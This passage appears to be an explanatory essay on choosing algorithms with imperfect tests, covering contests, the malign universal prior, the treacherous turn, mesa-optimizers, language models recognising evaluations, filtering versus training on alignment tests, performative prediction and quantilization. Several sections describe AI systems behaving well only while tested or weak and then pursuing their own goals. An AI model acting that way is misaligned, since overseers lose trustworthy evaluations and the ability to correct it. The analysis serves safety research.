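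The results contradicted one prediction, that tripling both the contestants and the prizes, from one winner out of two to three out of six, would raise the standard deviation to 6.8. It was 6.0, slightly lower than in the two-person contest. The experiment still supports the account of risk-taking, but it doesn't test whether risk-taking helps weak contestants displace strong ones, because all the students had the same average to work with.

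### Which makers fit the model

Trading contests are a fairly good example of this. The maker of a trading algorithm can borrow money or concentrate on a few shares, which greatly widens the spread of a month's returns without changing the average much. Someone who expects to lose an ordinary contest has good reason to do this.

A test with 400 separately marked questions leaves much less room for gambling, because the number of questions largely determines how much luck affects the score. A developer can't choose to have a one-in-ten chance of scoring 100%. The contest model also gives each contestant one attempt, while a developer with many private variants can publish the luckiest. Best-of-n answers from a language model fit the contest model worst if the language model has no information about how many answers will compete.

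The effect of risk-taking also depends on whether the risk changes an algorithm's quality or only its score. Fang and Noe assume that a contestant's ability is fixed and that gambling only adds noise to its performance. A developer who tries an unproven design is gambling on true quality. If that design scores well on a sound test, it is probably good. Fang and colleagues point out that risk-taking in research contests can raise the expected quality of the best design. A chooser who wants a new algorithm may therefore want developers to take risks when they design it, but not when they are scored.

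### Every possible program as the pool

The *universal prior*, also called the Solomonoff prior, is an idealised method of prediction whose pool contains every possible computer program. Each program's weight halves with every extra bit of length. To predict the next item in a sequence, the method discards every program whose output conflicts with the data so far, then adds up the weights of the remaining programs that predict each possible continuation. A program's score therefore depends on its record of correct predictions and its length, but not on how long it takes to run.

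In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of the most heavily weighted programs might contain reasoning beings who predict well in order to gain influence. Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the argument in more detail. Its main steps are:

1. Very short programs can simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells governed by a few simple rules, is one example of how simple rules can produce complex behaviour.
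2. Some of these universes, if they run for long enough, will contain beings who have goals and can reason about how to achieve them.
3. These beings could discover that their universe is a simple program, and so that its output contributes to predictions made with the universal prior elsewhere.
4. Some of them would want to influence decisions in other universes, for example to obtain resources there.
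5. They could work out what a decision-maker who uses the prior is likely to observe, and control some part of their universe so that its output matches those observations. Their program would then keep its weight.
6. When an important decision arrives, they could change the prediction to suit their own goals.

Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify such a universe and a way to read its output, while the observations behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes. The beings can also concentrate on predicting well in the few universes and decisions where they could gain influence, which increases their share of the weight in those cases.

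More data would not expose the strategic programs while they keep predicting correctly. Suppose an honest program and a strategic one have both predicted everything correctly, and the strategic one is 10 bits longer. The honest program has 1,024 times the weight, and the ratio is still 1,024 after another million correct predictions from both. If the strategic program is instead 10 bits shorter, it has 1,024 times the weight of the honest one until it changes its prediction.

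### Objections to the argument

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that a program can predict well and later turn hostile without needing an extra instruction to switch, which would make it longer than a program that simply predicts well. The program contains only the laws and starting state of a universe, and the beings in that universe decide when to change the prediction.

The beings might also be unable to control the output. The simplest way to read data from a universe might be to sample a place beyond their reach, or to start sampling before life appears, and they can't observe which place the program reads. Christiano replies that an honest program that simulates our universe also needs a complicated instruction to find the relevant data, and only relative simplicity matters. The beings could also try to control many possible outputs at once.

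Simulating other universes could take the beings more resources than the influence is worth, but Xu answers that the resources needed are roughly fixed while the number of universes to influence is large. Groups with opposite aims might also cancel each other out. However, the simplest universe could dominate a particular decision, because a universe's weight falls exponentially with the length of its description. Alternatively, 100 equally influential groups could each try to exert influence with a probability of 1%, so that they rarely interfered with each other.

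*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises what seems the most serious difficulty. No computer program can calculate the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't calculate it either, and they can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could study a computable approximation, but any practical approximation has to limit or penalise slow programs, and the program they live in is extremely slow. If the approximation included their own universe, they would also have to simulate themselves. The simulation would always lag behind them, so they might learn which prediction to change only after it was too late.

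One reply in the comments is that steering a choice doesn't require reproducing it. For example, an expert who advises a government alongside nine others can guess what will make officials trust them without simulating the government. This shows that rough influence is possible, but the argument about the universal prior needs beings who can match a long series of observations exactly and then change the right prediction, so its conclusion remains doubtful. The limited point about selection is much firmer. When a pool contains both honest and strategic predictors, a selector can't tell them apart by their perfect records if the strategic ones have had no reason to deviate yet.

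### The treacherous turn

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant gives the universal prior and the *treacherous turn* as examples of adversarial Goodhart. In a treacherous turn, an AI system behaves well while it is too weak to resist correction and pursues its own goals once it is strong enough. The chooser's goal, V, is a system that always does what people want, but the score, U, covers only cases where the system couldn't have taken control. A system with some other goal, W, has a reason to score well in those cases because doing so brings it closer to the power it needs.

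Testing algorithms on random inputs, as in Garrabrant's original example, gives some protection against this. If the test inputs are a random sample of all the inputs the algorithm will ever receive, no algorithm can treat test inputs differently from the rest. An algorithm can still misbehave on rare inputs, and one that does so once in 1,000 inputs has a 67% chance of getting through a 400-input test without misbehaving. But its average performance is still nearly as good as its score suggests, unless the rare failures are extremely harmful.

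The protection disappears when deployment has features that no test includes, such as access to real money or a later date. An algorithm that reacts to those features can behave perfectly on any number of test questions, and adding more candidates to the pool would not help.

### Selected algorithms that optimize

An algorithm can pursue the wrong goal without planning a betrayal. Manheim considers what happens when a search selects an algorithm that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it looks for ways to achieve some goal. AI researchers call the selected algorithm a *mesa-optimizer* and the search the *base optimizer*.

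Manheim separates *selection*, in which someone can try many options and discard the failures with little harm, from *control*, in which a system acts on the world and its mistakes have real consequences. Choosing a navigation program in a simulator is selection. Once the program steers a real ship, it is a control system, and a mistake that would have been harmless in the simulator can sink the ship.

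The selected algorithm can fail in several ways. It may be more capable than the search that chose it and find ways around the limits of the chooser's model. It may have different goals from the chooser, or a different model of the world. Or it may use a cruder model than the chooser's and make a mistake the chooser would have avoided. For example, a navigation program may treat a current as constant even though its designers know the current changes with the tide.

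Only some of these cases are adversarial. The navigation program with the crude model isn't, and a test that includes a changing tide would expose the problem. But an algorithm that has different goals and understands the test might pass it anyway.

Manheim's account is conceptual and includes no estimate of how often searches produce optimizers. A search over simple prediction formulas is unlikely to find one. The possibility matters more when the candidates are AI agents that already plan and may know they are being evaluated.

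### Models that recognise tests

Language models can often detect when they are being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises early evidence. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, remarked without prompting during an information-retrieval task that it might be taking a test. Researchers later showed Claude Sonnet 3.7 transcripts of alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It identified them as tests and often identified their purpose.

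Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) conclude in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models, the most capable ones available, can often recognise an evaluation. Their benchmark combines transcripts from the evaluations that developers currently report when they release models with transcripts of ordinary use. It measures how reliably each model can tell the two apart and how easy each evaluation is to recognise. The researchers calibrate their questions separately for each model because the way they ask can affect the measured recognition rate.

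The rate at which models recognise tests varies from test to test. A model may easily recognise that an artificial scenario with an obvious moral dilemma is a test, but fail to recognise a test that uses a request copied from a real user. A model may also be able to identify a test when a researcher asks about it, but not consider whether it is being tested when it is working on the task.

A model's score becomes misleading only if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Even then, the effect on selection depends on how much the change in score varies between candidates. If recognition raises every score by the same amount, the chooser still picks the same candidate.

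Recognition does more damage when its effect differs between candidates. In the 400-question example, suppose the effect on scores has a standard deviation of 2 points across candidates and is unrelated to quality and luck. The reliability of the scores then falls from 0.43 to 0.30. Recognition raises the winner's score by 1.7 points more than the average candidate's in a pool of 10, and by 2.8 points more in a pool of 100, because a larger pool gives the chooser more opportunity to select for the effect.

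Lengthening the test would help less than usual, because the extra questions would be just as recognisable as the old ones. Quadrupling the number of questions would raise the reliability to 0.75 if luck were the only source of error, but to only 0.43 with the recognition effect. Questions that models can't distinguish from ordinary use would reduce the effect. Li and colleagues designed their benchmark to work with future evaluations too, so test makers can use it to check whether new questions are harder to recognise.

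## Filtering, taking the top score, and training on the test

Making test questions harder to recognise improves a test, but what a good score means also depends on how people use the test. Someone choosing a candidate can *filter*, by setting a pass mark in advance and keeping the first candidate that reaches it. They can also *take the top score*, by testing a whole pool and keeping the highest scorer, as in most of the examples so far. Or a developer can *train on the test*, by changing a candidate until it scores well.

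In 2025 Matt MacDermott, an AI alignment researcher, illustrated the difference with two people, Alice and Bob, who each want to give £1,000,000 to someone who speaks French. Both use the same test, translating "I want a million pounds" into French. Alice asks passers-by until one can do it, and that person probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the test. The first person to walk past uses a chatbot to translate the phrase if necessary and takes the money, so Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else on the street.

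### A fixed pass mark

Suppose a share p of possible candidates is good, and a good candidate passes the test with probability τ and a bad one with probability f. If the candidates are independent draws, each passes with probability s = τp + f(1 − p), and one that passes is good with probability τp / s. This probability does not depend on how many candidates are tried.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a study of language-model answers and imperfect checkers, gives the corresponding formula for a chooser who can test at most n candidates:

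chance of ending with a good candidate = [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ] × τp / s.

The first factor is the chance that at least one candidate passes, which rises with n. The second is the chance that the accepted candidate is good, which does not depend on n. The formula also holds if the chooser tests all n candidates and picks at random among those that pass.

MacDermott's main example concerns AI models that may or may not be *aligned* with their developers' intentions. The developers have a list of training ideas, and an idea picked at random has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model. They also have a test that is 90% accurate for aligned and misaligned models alike. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of models pass, the developers need about 5.6 attempts on average to find one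 that does. With a limit of ten attempts, they have an 86% chance of finding a model that passes and a 43% chance of ending up with an aligned one.

### A pass mark that rises with the pool

When the chooser takes the top score, a candidate's pass mark is the best score among its rivals. In the 400-question example, this pass mark averages 74.5% in a pool of 10 and 79.9% in a pool of 1,000.

The effect is clearest in the mixed pool, where one candidate in 1,000 scores 100% but is really 20 points worse than average. About 5% of the sound candidates score above 75%, as do all the faulty ones. The table compares taking the top score with picking at random among the candidates above 75%.

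| Candidates tested | Chance that the top scorer is faulty | Chance that a random candidate above 75% is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2% |

A filter with this pass mark needs about 20 tests on average, and the accepted candidate has an expected lead of 2.3 points. In the same mixed pool, taking the top score gave a lead of at most 2.0 points for any pool size. If no candidates are faulty, however, the accepted candidate leads by 2.7 points and the top scorer of 1,000 by 4.3.

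*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) makes a related argument about hard prompts, for which a language model rarely produces an acceptable answer. For a given number of acceptable answers in the pool, adding unacceptable ones can only raise the chance that the top scorer is unacceptable.

### Training on an easily fooled test

MacDermott then supposes that the test is easy to fool, meaning that every misaligned model that fails it has almost the same parameters as a misaligned model that passes. If the developers penalise failing the test during training, the penalty will probably push a misaligned model that would have failed towards the similar one that passes. Almost every model then passes, but only 10% of them are aligned. MacDermott presents the 50% for filtering as a mathematical result and the 10% for training as a likely outcome, because nobody can be sure how the penalty would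 change training.

A published reply argues that this comparison leaves something out. It uses Bayes' rule in the form of odds, where the odds are the chance that a model is aligned divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after passing = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds before the test.

Both factors on the right depend on how the developers trained the model. With filtering, the ratio of pass rates is 9 and the starting odds are 1 to 9, so the final odds are even. Training on the test may reduce the ratio to 1, but it may also raise the share of aligned models. The next table gives the share of aligned models at which training on the test would match filtering in MacDermott's example.

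| Ratio of pass rates after training on the test | Share of aligned models needed to match filtering |
|---|---|
| 9 | 10% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% |

The reply describes how the share of aligned models might rise. A model's values may become harder to change as training goes on, and a weak model may not yet be able to fake its answers. Developers could then use even a crude test early in training to steer the model towards good values. By the end, every capable model would pass, so the test would no longer work as a check, but more of the models might be aligned. The share can also fall. For instance, penalising models that report their mistakes could favour dishonest models over honest ones that make a few mistakes.

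Measurements of this trade-off are scarce. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a language model to write Python programs, using other language models to judge them. The smaller judge recognised slightly more of the correct programs than the larger one, but a larger share of the programs it accepted were wrong, and its rewards were less useful for training. The paper warns that this share depends on both the judge and how often the trained model wrote correct programs, so the share combines the two factors in the odds formula. Each judge was also used in only one training run.

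MacDermott's calculation proves that filtering independent candidates preserves the information in the test. The reply proves that this isn't enough to make filtering the better choice. But if training fully spoiled the test in this example, it would have to raise the base-rate odds ninefold to make up for the loss, and the reply doesn't show that training on any real test of alignment would do that. If a test is easy to game and developers have no particular reason to think that training on it teaches the right thing, holding it back seems wiser. The case for training is stronger when passing the test is part of what developers want, as when a program must return its answer in a certain format.

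### Rare successes and weak tests

Filtering can't do much when good candidates are rare and the test is weak. MacDermott considers a case where 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test. Passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, which is a chance of about 2%.

Several independent tests could achieve more. If aligned models pass each test 90% of the time and misaligned ones 45% of the time, a model that passes seven such tests has a 56% chance of being aligned. The developers would have to train about 118 models on average to find one that passes all seven. In the reply's hypothetical, each training run costs $10 billion, so even the 5.6 attempts in the original example would cost $56 billion.

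Running the same test again is a poor substitute for running a new one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out that repeated verdicts on one candidate are not independent, and that a majority vote makes acceptance less reliable if it raises bad candidates' pass rate by a larger factor than good candidates'. Suppose good candidates pass 90% of the time and bad ones 70%. Even if the verdicts on each candidate vary only by chance, taking the majority of three raises these rates to 97% and 78%, so the ratio between them falls from 1.29 to 1.24.

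### Ideas that succeed or fail together

The number of attempts doesn't affect the odds when the chooser knows the base rate. Developers who are unsure of the base rate should treat each failure as evidence that their ideas are worse than they thought. In the discussion of the reply, this is the main objection to assuming that trials are independent, because the same community produced all the ideas.

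Suppose there is an even chance that 19% of the ideas on the list work or that only 1% do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. That chance falls to 25% if the first pass comes after ten failures, and to 12% after twenty. Developers who always continue until something passes end up with an aligned model 38% of the time. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. Continuing until something passes then gives a 10% chance of an aligned model, no better than training on the easily fooled test.

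*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in answers to mathematics problems. It grouped the problems by how many attempts a language model needed before an automatic checker accepted an answer, and human experts then re-marked the accepted answers. Accepted answers were wrong more often on problems that had needed more attempts. This can happen without the checker becoming less accurate, because a long run of failures usually means the problem is hard and correct answers are rare.

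The reply recommends using the test to identify and drop bad ideas. If one idea in ten always produces an aligned model, the others never do, and the test's errors are independent, then an idea whose models pass twice in a row has a 90% chance of being the good one. This is a better use of the test than drawing ideas at random, but it makes the search adaptive. MacDermott accepts that real developers let earlier scores guide them and aim for the highest score, which introduces adaptive overfitting. A critic compared this to an evolutionary algorithm, which still exploits a test, though more slowly than direct training does. MacDermott answers that practical experience in machine learning strongly supports keeping some measurements out of training.

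### Three ways to intervene

Alice selected people who could already translate the phrase, while Bob's poster gave people who couldn't a reason to find a way. Bob's failure is a case of causal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Someone who picks out days when many people carry umbrellas will mostly find rainy ones, but carrying more umbrellas doesn't cause rain.

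Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where an intervention can break the link between quality and score. One is the score itself, as when a teacher alters the marks. Another is a step between quality and score. For instance, careful programmers may write better documentation, which a grader rewards. If a developer then adds documentation to every program, the scores rise without any change in quality, and documentation is no longer a useful sign of care.

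The third is a shared cause of score and quality. Suppose more training data improves both, and differences in data add variation with a standard deviation of 2 points to each. Score and quality also have separate influences, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is then 0.8. If the developer gives every candidate the maximum amount of data, quality rises throughout the pool, but the correlation falls to zero, so the score no longer helps the developer choose among the candidates.

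A chooser who only selects can still misunderstand these causes. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the resulting errors as regressional or extremal, because the chooser hasn't changed anything.

### Algorithms that change their surroundings

Garrabrant's claim that choosing an algorithm can't produce causal Goodhart relies on the choice having no effect on performance. That assumption is reasonable for a program that labels photographs, but it can fail when people act on an algorithm's output. Manheim and Garrabrant describe someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Enough windmills in one area slow the wind, so the model no longer applies, even if it was perfectly accurate before.

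*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. If a bank expects a borrower to default, it may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper treats deploying a model as an intervention and measures the model's error on the resulting data.

Their simplest example is a biased coin with a visible feature x that is either +1 or −1. A model with setting θ predicts that the probability of heads is 0.5 + θx. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 + 0.2x before anyone uses the model and 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2θx afterwards, so the coin moves towards the prediction. The table gives the average squared error of three candidates.

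| Setting θ | Error on past data | Error in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.210 | 0.194 |
| 0.25 | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| 0.33 | 0.228 | 0.183 |

Past data rank the three candidates in exactly the wrong order. Neither more past data nor a held-out set from the same period would help. The second candidate is *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining it on the data it produces would give the same model. The third's prediction is too high, at 83% when the true chance is 77%, but it has the lowest error because it makes the coin more predictable.

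The chooser may therefore not want lower error in use. A later overview, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), points out that an algorithm can do well either by predicting people or by steering them, and that steering requires scale, reach and visibility. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) argues that accurate predictions are always possible despite such feedback, but often undesirable. For example, a bank's model is accurate if it predicts defaults that the bank's high interest rates then cause.

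In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) stress that this can happen without anyone manipulating anything. If a navigation app sends every driver leaving a concert down the fastest road, that road becomes congested. To find the best model, a chooser has to compare how each candidate performs on the data its deployment would produce. A shared test set can't supply those data, so a chooser with 100 candidates might need 100 trial deployments or a good simulation of how people would respond.

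### Trading strategies and recommenders

Trading strategies are one example, because buying a share tends to raise its price. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves that past prices alone can't show how a strategy will perform in use, because they don't include the effects of trades nobody made. In one of the paper's models, a bold forecaster predicts the full size of a price signal and a cautious one predicts a quarter of it. With a noise variance of 0.25, their squared errors on past data are 0.25 and 0.81. Trading on a forecast pushes the price against the signal. Once the bold forecaster's trades cancel more than 60% of the signal, the cautious forecaster is more accurate at the same level of adoption. If the bold forecaster's trades cancel the whole signal, its error is 1.25 and the cautious forecaster's is 0.50.

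Schmitt also shows how to measure the effect. Traders can randomly vary the size or timing of their orders and see how prices respond. If they trade too little to move the market, an ordinary backtest may be adequate, no matter how complicated the strategy is.

Evidence from real strategies suggests that feedback is often a minor problem. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, examined 1,726 strategies that ten financial institutions had sold to large investors. Annual risk-adjusted returns were 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points lower after launch than in the backtest. The main reason was timing. Strategies launched after an unusually good period for their type tended to decline most, and the difference in decline between the best-timed and worst-timed fifths was more than four percentage points. Launching many similar strategies at once, a rough measure of crowding, didn't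 predict the average decline. It made backtests less informative about the first six months but had no comparable effect over twelve. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from selecting on a lucky period, although the number of launches is a poor measure of how much money followed each strategy.

Recommendation algorithms can affect one another during a test. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin et al., 2023) studies experiments in which two algorithms serve different users but learn from everyone's behaviour. Suppose one algorithm shows users many new videos and the other shows only proven favourites. The second can learn from the first which new videos are popular, without showing its own users the bad ones. If the second wins and replaces the first, it loses that source of information.

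Brennan and colleagues found signs of this effect in an experiment on a large recommender system, where some countries received an algorithm that promoted recent content. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, engagement with the promoted content was higher in those whose users watched more of the same content as users in the test countries. Letting each algorithm learn only from its own users reduces the problem but also gives both less data, which may harm one more than the other. Unlike in most earlier examples, a candidate's score in this kind of test depends on which other candidates are in the pool.

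Garrabrant's claim holds for his example, where the inputs stay the same whichever algorithm wins. For a large trading strategy or a recommender, comparing the candidates may be pure selection, but deploying the winner is an intervention.

### Choosing at random from the top

*Quantilization* is a compromise between picking a candidate at random and taking the top scorer. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research organisation, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The chooser ranks the candidates by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If the candidates are independent draws, this is almost the same as filtering with a pass mark that a fraction q of candidates would reach.

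No candidate is more than 1/q times as likely to be chosen as in a random pick. If the score ignores some kind of harm, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of a random candidate, even if the chooser doesn't know which candidates are harmful or why. The limit is 10 times for q = 10% and 100 times for q = 1%.

In the mixed pool, a random candidate loses 0.02 points to the fault on average. The table shows what quantilization would achieve in that pool, with leads in percentage points.

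| Top fraction q | Chance of choosing a faulty candidate | Expected lead if none are faulty | Expected lead in the mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 2% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 10% | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 4.4 | −20 |

Caution lowers quality when nothing is wrong with the pool. In that case, a chooser who uses the top 5% instead of the top 0.1% loses 1.7 points.

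Best-of-n has a similar limit, because it makes no candidate more than n times as likely to be chosen as a random pick would. Quantilization gives a larger true lead under the same limit. Picking from the top 10% of a sound pool gives a lead of 2.3 points, compared with 2.0 for the best of ten. Taylor proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

According to *when to use quantilization*, the best selection rule depends on what the score might leave out. If the hidden losses can't exceed a modest amount, it may be better to take the top scorer and accept the risk. If the score also leaves out benefits that could be arbitrarily large, only a random pick has a guarantee, because choosing from the top might exclude the candidates that provide those benefits. Quantilization suits cases where hidden effects can be very bad but not very good, and random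 candidates are known to be fairly safe. A comment on *explained simply quantilizers* recommends it when a safe starting policy is easy to specify but its possible harms are not.

The guarantee depends on the make-up of the pool. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows that choosing at random above a threshold works well when few options have false rewards. For example, if observed rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 1% of the options are corrupt, at most a tenth of those above 0.9 are corrupt, so their average true reward is at least 0.81. In MacDermott's example, nine out of ten random models are misaligned, so a limit of ten times that rate exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. The limit would also fail if makers learned the rule and all inflated their scores, because it is based on how they behaved before.

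*Embedded Agency* asks where a trustworthy pool would come from, and warns that lowering q appears to improve performance at first but may then cause sudden failure. In the mixed pool, results improve as q falls from 50% to 5%, but at 0.1% every choice is faulty. Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. Someone who picks from the top 10% three times, building each new pool from the previous choice, can multiply the expected harm by up to 1,000.
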